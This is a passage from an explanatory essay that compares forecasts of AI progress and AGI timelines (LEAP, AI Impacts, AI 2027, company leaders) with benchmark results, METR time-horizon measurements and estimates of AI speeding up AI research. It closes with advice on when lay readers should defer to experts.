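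On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, the panel again underestimated progress, but sources differ on the score AI reached. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd says AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

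The figures most likely differ because they come from different models or different problems. The test's organisers keep changing the problems, and the institute's 33% is for the set from the third quarter of 2025. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that this set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A score of 53% would mean solving eight of 15. With so few problems, a model whose true success rate was about 40% could easily solve five in one set and eight in another, so the 20-point difference means little. Either score is well above the panel's forecast for 2026 and at least equals its forecast for 2030, so the panel underestimated the pace of progress whichever score is right.

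The same reader noted that before GPT-5.2, the leading models had solved one problem each, but not the same one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, so its advance on what AI systems could already do was smaller than the jump from one to five suggests.

A simple trend line did better on a different question, when AI would forecast as well as superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute compares the two on ForecastBench, using a version of the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that the best AI systems were 0.017 points behind superforecasters and had improved by 0.015 points in a year. Extending that trend gave November 2026 as the date when AI would match superforecasters,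 with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters, four months before the extrapolation's central estimate. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, in the newsletter Telling the Future, explains that "parity" means the difference is too small to distinguish statistically. The newsletter's author, who works with an AI forecasting company, compares AI's good results in recent tournaments to exhibition matches. Even so, the extrapolation was off by months, while many of the panel's judgements about AI tests were off by years.

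### The unsolved problem in mathematics

The researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 may have missed by the most years. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054.

In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Todd writes that the proof still needs formal validation, which could take several years. If it holds, the median researcher's forecast of 2054 was about 28 years too late. If mathematicians find a fatal gap, that forecast can't yet be scored. Todd also cites hundreds of other open problems that OpenAI claimed in October to have solved, so the researchers may have underestimated AI's progress in mathematics even if this proof fails.

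LEAP's experts expected a solution sooner, though their question also counted AI that "substantially" assisted a human solver. In August and September 2025 they gave it a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). Todd gave it 7% by the end of 2027. The early figures were low partly because the Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and the only award so far took more than seven. Several panellists thought this delay made a positive answer by 2027 almost impossible, whatever AI could do.

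In explaining their forecasts, the panellists also relied on other people's opinions. Those with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might need a year or a year and a half. One expert with a low forecast cited the Clay institute's president, a mathematician, who said that June that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems. If OpenAI's proof is correct, Hassabis was much more accurate than the president, although the solution came from a rival company and about two months later than he had suggested.

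In 2025, Gary Marcus called a similar forecast by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, "pure fantasy". A valid proof would count against Marcus, as the radiology forecast counts against Hinton.

### Outside forecasters with short timelines

At the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress to the public, asked its followers to forecast how AI would advance that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares 421 people's forecasts with what happened. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040, much shorter timelines than those of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less.

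| Measure, end of 2025 | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
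| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters were almost exactly right on two of the five tests, underestimated progress on two and overestimated it on one. On FrontierMath they did better than Todd, who made his forecast about half a year later with more information. He predicted a lower score for the end of 2026 than they did for the end of 2025.

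Survey respondents underestimated revenue by nearly half. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, but Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct figure would have produced too low a forecast, $19.2 billion. Respondents also expected much more public concern about AI than there was.

Ajeya Cotra came third out of the 421, which is better evidence of her judgement than a title or a prize. But this is only one year's result, and people who volunteer through a newsletter about AI aren't a random sample of those who expect AGI soon. AI Digest and Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project worked on the analysis with Epoch AI, so organisations with an interest in these forecasts helped assess them.

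The AI Futures Project has graded *AI 2027* too. It estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and in August 2026 it raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. At 65% of the predicted pace, an event that the scenario placed in April 2027, two years after publication, would arrive in about May 2028. At 70% to 90%, it would arrive between July 2027 and February 2028.

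The graders wrote the scenario, and they also decide which predictions to count and how to weigh events that aren't measured in numbers. Someone who thinks the scenario was wrong about things the graders left out would score it lower. Still, they published a grade showing that progress had been slower than their best-known work predicted, and they raised the grade only after progress sped up. Todd accepts their figures and ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

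The scenario overestimated how fast AI would improve but underestimated how much customers would pay for it. It projected annualized revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion, according to Todd.

### Company leaders

Todd compares all these groups over 18 months and concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, that AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and that company leaders were too optimistic "only a little". He writes that a reader could have done well by taking whatever the leaders said would happen in six months and expecting it in six to 18 months.

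Todd has a personal interest in this conclusion, because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of falling for the companies' hype. But he publishes his own misses. Of his five formal forecasts, three have stayed within the range he gave and two were much too slow.

His verdict on the leaders looks generous compared with the results in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Of the five forecasts it had settled by September 2026, only one came true, and none of the four failures underestimated the pace of progress. Three came from company leaders: Dario Amodei on how much code AI would write, Elon Musk on AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025. The fourth was Hinton's forecast about radiologists. The successful forecast was a bet by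 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

Five forecasts are too few to give a failure rate. The site also selects the loudest public predictions, which tend to be the most extreme, and uses AI models to check its verdicts. The individual cases are more informative than the total.

In March 2025 Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Todd's rule would stretch six months to 18, or until September 2026. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code had passed 80% by May 2026, so the forecast was perhaps a year too early for Amodei's own company. But he hadn't limited it to Anthropic, which is well ahead of most companies in using AI. A leader can also help make this kind of forecast come true by deciding how his own engineers work.

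Whether Altman's forecast failed depends on how one reads its wording. He wrote that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce in 2025 and materially change what companies produce. Companies did use agents that year, but how much the agents changed their output is disputed. Musk's forecast clearly failed, because no system in 2025 came close to being better than every person at everything.

In August 2023 Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that in two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person to someone who talked to it for an hour. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* cites this forecast and says it sounded a lot like AGI. Many users would say that the models of 2026 meet Amodei's description, but few would say that they can do nearly all cognitive work. The forecast was about right as Amodei worded it but wrong as the commenter read it, so a scorer has to choose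 which version to score.

These cases support a narrower version of Todd's claim. Leaders have been fairly accurate about what AI systems would soon be able to do, especially in programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check the work. Their predictions of effects on ordinary workplaces and their sweeping claims about intelligence have been much too early.

Even a small proportional error becomes large in a forecast that spans several years. In January 2025 Hassabis put AGI "probably three to five years away". If developments take one to three times as long as leaders predict, his range becomes three to 15 years, or 2028 to 2040, which is close to Bengio's. This correction is based on forecasts that looked a few months ahead, and nobody knows whether it holds for longer ones.

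### Why forecasts that resolve early look too slow

Many of the most dramatic misses are forecasts for dates that are still years away. LEAP's FrontierMath forecast was for 2030, and the AI Impacts date for mathematics was 2054. We can already call these forecasts too slow because progress was fast, but if progress had been slow, we could not yet call them too fast.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 milestones a 20% chance of happening by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by the end of 2030. When 2026 ends, 20 have happened, as she expected. A reviewer who examines only those 20 finds that each happened at least four years before her median date and concludes that her forecasts are always too slow. None of the other 80 can count as late yet, because their median date is still four years away. The reviewer should have compared the number of milestones that had happened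 with the 20 she expected.

Predictions for a single year have the same problem before the year is over. *Hurtling through 2026* had already counted one prediction as false by midyear, because Anthropic's models had got further in Pokémon games than the prediction allowed. A prediction that AI won't do something by December can be proved wrong at any point in the year but can't be confirmed until December, so any review written before then will overstate how often such predictions fail.

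This bias doesn't explain everything. The questions in the 2025 survey had fixed dates, so every one counted whether progress was fast or slow, and the forecasters still slightly underestimated progress overall. The bias also can't account for results that forecasters thought nearly impossible. If the LEAP experts had given a 20% chance to a score of 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026, there would be nothing to explain, but few can have given it anything like that chance, because most expected less than 90% even by 2030.

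Reviewers add further selection bias when they choose which results to write about, because a test that AI unexpectedly masters makes a better article than one where scores rose about as much as people expected. The fairest comparison would fix the questions and dates in advance and publish every result. LEAP could do this as more of its forecasts come due.

### What a good score says about AGI

In the 2025 survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 gave higher forecasts for the tests than the rest, but they were no more accurate. Those with longer timelines did very slightly better, but Epoch AI considers the difference statistically insignificant. If fast progress on tests meant that AGI was near, the forecasters with the shortest timelines should have been the most accurate.

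One reason is that people can agree on how AI will score on tests but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree mainly about how strongly a high score indicates that AGI is close, rather than about how fast scores will rise. If AI passes every test on schedule, both men will have forecast the tests well, but one of their AGI dates will still be wrong by decades.

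The 2022 tournament gave a similar result for longer-term views. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the questions that had resolved, and found that accuracy had almost no relation to how dangerous they thought the rest of the century would be. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on long-term questions is slow and that good short-term substitutes are hard to find.

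Forecasts of AI's effects on ordinary life have mostly been closer than forecasts of its test results. Todd says that most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work in the United States by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%. Even this error may come from the survey rather than the forecasters. Murphy and colleagues had told panellists that the share was 2% in late 2024, based on a study whose later version gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. Panellists who answered 4% were therefore predicting that the share would double. Measured from the revised figure, it grew by about 40%, so the panel may have expected faster growth than occurred.

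Todd and most other forecasters also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he says there has been none. Revenue is the main exception. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach an annual rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Customers wouldn't pay that much for a product that only did well on tests, though revenue also rises when businesses are experimenting and don't yet know whether AI saves them money.

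This pattern appeared before ChatGPT's successors did. Open Philanthropy published an analysis of a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, in which forecasters underestimated AI's progress on tests and overestimated growth in computing power, research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, says that AI becomes more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. This supports Kokotajlo's forecasts of automated programming more than it supports forecasts that AI will do most office jobs by 2030.

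Metaculus runs a prominent forecast of when a "weakly general" AI system will exist, meaning a single system that passes a fixed list of tests, including a conversation in which it must seem human and a difficult old Atari game. In July 2026 the median forecast from about 1,800 people was August 2028, a later date than the median in August 2025, even though test scores rose sharply over that period.

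A forecast date can slip like this without anyone having been wrong. Suppose someone gives an event a 25% chance in each of the four years from 2025 to 2028, which puts her median at the end of 2026. If 2025 passes without the event, the remaining three years become equally likely, and her median moves to the middle of 2027. The Metaculus list is also an awkward target, because no company earns money by building a system to pass those particular tests. So the slip doesn't show that AI progress was slow, but it does show that not every AI forecast moved earlier in 2026, and this exception is one of the most widely quoted.

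Nobody can score Hinton's or Bengio's forecasts of AGI yet, because their ranges start in 2028. The tournament's first direct question about AGI resolves in 2030, when the organisers will check whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists. In 2022 the experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. A yes will therefore favour the experts by a likelihood ratio of 9, while a no will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 (99 to 91), because both groups thought a no was far more likely.

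## What expert opinion adds to the evidence behind it

Nobody can judge the accuracy of Hinton's or Bengio's date for AGI yet, but readers can examine the evidence that forecasters use. Much of it is public, so anyone who weighs both the evidence and the forecasts may count the same evidence twice.

Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of having a disease. A blood test comes back positive for 90% of people who have it and 15% of people who don't, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 6. She sees that her result is positive and multiplies her odds by 6, which raises her estimate to 40%. Then her doctor, who has seen only that result, phones to say that she may well have the disease. If she multiplies her odds by 6 again, she reaches 80%, even though the call gave her no new evidence.

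The call should change her mind only if the doctor knows something she doesn't, such as what he felt when he examined her, or is better at interpreting the test. If she had thought the likelihood ratio was only 2, she would have reached 18%, and the doctor's view should move her to 40%. She should replace her own interpretation with his. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios would wrongly give 57%.

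The same applies to AGI. Once a reader has allowed for some evidence *E*, the likelihood ratio of an expert's opinion is:

P(opinion, given *E* and that AGI is near) ÷ P(opinion, given *E* and that AGI isn't near)

An expert whose forecast follows from the public evidence *E* alone would make the same forecast whether or not AGI is near, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The ratio is above 1 only if she has private evidence or judges the public evidence better than the reader does.

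When several experts respond to the same report, it is easy to count the same evidence more than once. Mowshowitz says that the AI Futures Project, Dwarkesh Patel and Paul Christiano all revised their forecasts in response to METR's November report on Anthropic. Suppose a reader gives short timelines a 20% probability and thinks the report deserves a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises her estimate to 27%. If she then treats the three revisions as three more pieces of evidence of the same strength, her estimate rises to 56%, mostly because she has counted one report four times.

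This is easier to avoid when forecasters explain what changed their views. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant AI completing eight-hour software tasks by August. Progress turned out to be only somewhat faster than before. Greenblatt, who works at the nonprofit Redwood Research, based this on METR's public figures, so a reader who has already taken them into account needn't adjust again because he did. Hinton's range is harder to handle, because nobody else knows how much of it comes from data the reader has seen.

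### How METR measures time horizons

Forecasters with short timelines cite METR's time horizon more than any other evidence. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, defines the 50% horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that an AI has a 50% chance of completing. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. An AI is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

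METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. The curve has this form:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person takes, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *b* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half.

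Narayanan asks whether a model with a given score on an ordinary test is reliable on some tasks or unpredictable on all of them, and the same question applies to horizons. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. Greenblatt calculated a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for the first part of 2025. In January, METR (2026) changed its set of tasks, which lowered its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. Horizon estimates for some of the same models changed by as much as 57%. Four months is a reasonable middle estimate of the recent doubling time, but the choice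 of tasks affects it noticeably.

The newest time horizons are the least reliable. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to estimate the task length at which it fails half the time. If the model completes nearly every task, horizons of 20 hours and 60 hours fit the results almost equally well.

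On 20 November, METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Longer tasks help, but METR has only estimates of how long people would take to complete them.

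### From a month of work to AGI

A working month is about 167 hours, roughly ten times 16 hours, so a model's horizon has to double about 3.4 times to grow from 16 hours to a month. That takes about 14 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and about 24 if it doubles every seven. If the count starts in May 2026, AI would complete month-long software tasks half the time by the middle of 2027 or the spring of 2028.

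An employer may want a model that succeeds more than half the time. METR's 80% horizon for the same model was 3.1 hours, which is 5.8 doublings short of a month. Those doublings would take 23 months at the faster rate and 40 at the slower one, which moves the date to spring 2028 or autumn 2029.

Even then, a system that does a month of programming would be AGI only if several other things were true.

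1. **The trend has to continue.** It depends on spending as well as ideas. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, reports a common view that AGI will come before 2030 or much later, because computing clusters costing $1 trillion would be near the limit of what the American economy could sustain. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January figures, expects the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027, yet its author still considers the current rate suggestive of a median of three years to AGI.
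2. **Each doubling has to be about as hard as the last.** Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of two. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows whether the stretch from 16 hours to a month is easy or hard.
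3. **Skill at tidy tasks has to carry over to untidy ones.** METR's standard tasks come with clear instructions, and a computer can mark the answers. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole and not by automatic tests.
4. **Skill at software has to carry over to other work.** METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at fields such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found similar growth but very different horizons. If the horizon for some kind of work is 100 times shorter and doubles every four months, that work lags software by more than two years.
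5. **Newcomers' work has to be a good guide to experienced people's work.** The people METR times don't know the project beforehand. An employee who does may finish in far less time, so a month-long task on METR's scale may be only a few days' work for her.

Extrapolating the horizon is therefore a reasonable way to forecast progress on software tasks, but getting from there to a forecast of AGI depends mostly on judgement about the other conditions. A reader who doubts several of them can accept every figure METR has published and still not expect AGI until the 2040s.

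### The AI Futures model and its critic

Kokotajlo and Lifland think AI could overcome many of these obstacles by speeding up the research that removes them. The AI Futures Project's current model turns this idea into dates in three steps.

The model starts with METR's horizon and extends it as computing power grows and algorithms improve. AI counts as an automated coder once the horizon passes a threshold. The forecasters have to choose that threshold because nobody has observed a company that no longer needs programmers.

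Automated coding then speeds up research because a company can set up more experiments. The gain is limited, since the experiments still need computing power and some research work isn't coding.

In the last step, AI gets better at research taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. A company with better taste learns more from the same computing power, so it builds better AI sooner and improves its taste again. Whether this produces an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly taste improves and how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

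Public data are mostly about the first of these steps. There is little evidence about taste, but METR's November update contains some. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show current weakness in the skill most important to the model, but not how fast that skill is improving.

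The version published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 was simpler. One of its methods gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025 titotal, the blogger who later explained the error in LEAP's first report, criticized this in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take no more than 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite horizon in under four years, whether AI starts with tasks of one minute or one hour. titotal objected that the starting data made the forecast look rigorous but had little effect on the date. The curve also fitted METR's earlier measurements poorly, and a graph the forecasters had shared publicly didn't match the model's own curve.

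The group corrected some of the errors and defended the general shape. People can work on projects of almost any length, so an AI with all their abilities would have no upper limit on its horizon. A trend that reaches an unlimited horizon by some date has to bend upwards eventually. This is a fair reason to expect a bend, but it doesn't show that the bend has begun or how sharp it will be.

In December 2025 the group replaced the model. The new one forecast full automation of coding roughly three years later than the old one had, mainly because the group now expected less help from AI before then. METR's finding that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work bears directly on this assumption, which helps explain why the group's dates moved so much in November.

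A reader who deferred to the group in April 2025 would have accepted a date that partly reflected a questionable choice of curve. She would probably have missed the problem even if she had tried to check the code herself. To learn of it, she needed the model to be public and someone with the skill to criticise it.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Anthropic's figures on how much of its code AI writes show that its staff use AI heavily, but not how much faster the research goes. Suppose a researcher spends half her time coding and the rest choosing experiments, waiting for them and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, she works about 1.8 times faster overall, and even instant coding would only double her speed.

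Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argues that if a project strictly needs other work alongside the code, faster coding can increase output only up to a limit, even when output is measured by the amount of code produced. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

Asking researchers how much faster they have become doesn't settle it either. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little evidence about risk, partly because calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. In a METR trial with the AI tools of early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. The tools are much better now, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

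OpenAI's November 2026 update, *Research acceleration*, gives more detailed data on which tasks AI completes. OpenAI estimates that between March and October, its agents' success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. As TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out, OpenAI's figures on rising research activity don't independently establish that science is progressing faster.

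In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data like these to argue that forecasts based on METR's trend are badly mistaken. He calculates that AI can complete real research tasks with 80% success only if they take a person no more than about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in AI's favour, or nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. METR expected newcomers to take up to ten times as long as experts, but even a tenfold difference leaves a factor of three or four unexplained.

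Naam also says that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI has grown much more slowly than the trend predicts. That depends on the success rate he chose. Fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's four figures, and taking the middle of each range of task lengths, gives these rough results:

| Success rate | Horizon in March 2026 | Horizon in October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
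| 50% | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% row is especially uncertain, because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than the ones in the four figures. Researchers may also give harder work to better agents, which would hide some of the improvement. Still, the same data support both a believer's claim that AI's ability to do real research is growing nearly as fast as METR's trend and a sceptic's claim that its ability to do such work reliably has barely changed. Naam is right that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work today, but his evidence is weaker on whether its performance at work will catch up with its benchmark results.

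Anthropic has measured output more directly, by how fast its models' test scores rise. The public version of its August risk report said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a less certain estimate. Its central figure was just below 2, which the company thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public version made progress sound slower than the private one did, which doesn't fit the idea that companies always exaggerate.

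METR's own estimate in November was about 2, for tasks with clear instructions. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. A value of 1.1 would leave almost no acceleration to explain. Infobae adds that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, but Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it.

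AI is therefore probably speeding up research at the leading companies, though nobody outside them can say exactly how much. The effect on the date of AGI depends on how far away it was at the old pace. Permanently doubling the pace would bring AGI to about 2038 if it was 24 years away, as LEAP's conditional median of 2050 suggests, and would cut the wait to two years if it was four years away. The 2038 date is only an illustration, because the panel may already have allowed for some acceleration and one company's pace isn't the whole field's. AGI would arrive sooner still if the pace kept rising, but METR's finding alone can't show that it will.

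### Why people who see the same data disagree

LEAP's panellists write down the reasons for their forecasts, and all receive the same background figures with each question. Even so, Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between forecasters accounted for 51% of the total variation in their forecasts, with the other 49% coming from each person's own uncertainty. Someone who asks a single panellist therefore misses about half of the total.

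Sarma and colleagues trace the disagreement to three questions: how far current methods can go, how quickly AI improves once it helps with its own development, and how quickly the rest of society adopts it. More data on test scores alone would not settle any of these questions.

On the second question, people disagree about bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months, but said it wasn't confident and had changed its view several times during the assessment. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a study that found the biggest past improvements in algorithms needed large increases in computing hardware. If that remains true, a million AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips.

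People also differ over how reliable AI must be to be useful. A researcher who can check an agent's work in five minutes gains a lot from a 50% success rate, while a hospital pharmacist gains almost nothing, because she would have to check every prescription. Each may generalise from her own job when forecasting AI's effect on all jobs.

The panellists' written reasons also show how definitions affected their forecasts. Some forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems, for example, were lower because the Clay institute is slow to award the prizes. Two panellists could therefore agree entirely about AI's ability in mathematics and still give very different numbers, and an average of their numbers would hide that agreement.

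### When to defer

The best argument for deferring to experts is that lay readers are easily persuaded. *When Science Becomes Too Easy* (Scharrer et al., 2017) found that people who read science articles written for the public agreed more with the claims, and were more confident in their judgement, than people who read articles written for experts. The clearer articles made them feel more qualified than they were. MIT Technology Review says that people often misread METR's chart, and METR has to explain that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do any job for eight hours.

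A reader can allow for a writer's skill by treating the fact that she was convinced as evidence and estimating its strength. Suppose a skilled writer has a 70% chance of convincing her that AGI is near if it is, and a 50% chance if it isn't. Being convinced then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.4. If she started out thinking there was a 20% chance that AGI is near, she should move to 26%, however certain she feels. The same discount applies to a good essay arguing that AGI isn't near.

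Deferring to experts makes the most sense when they have seen something the reader can't and have said what it shows. METR's researchers saw Anthropic's internal data, including much that the company then redacted. Greenblatt, working from outside, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's much higher figure suggests that the private data mattered. A layperson has no better source on how fast Anthropic is improving, and should accept METR's estimate along with its wide range.

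The reader needn't accept a date for AGI on the same authority. METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine them. Its access also let it learn about research at one company, not about law firms or hospitals. An expert who concludes from METR's finding that AGI will arrive in 2028 is making further assumptions, and she can ask what they are.

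Some of those assumptions are technical, such as how quickly research taste improves. Experts disagree about them and nobody has a good record of predicting them, so relying on the most famous expert, or the one with the most persuasive essay, is little better than guessing. A survey of a broad group is a better starting point, because it includes the disagreement.

Other assumptions concern ordinary work, which a layperson may know more about than an AI researcher. A ward manager can judge whether software that succeeds half the time would let her hospital employ fewer nurses. If an AGI forecast depends on success at programming soon carrying over to jobs like hers, she has good reason to evaluate that assumption herself.
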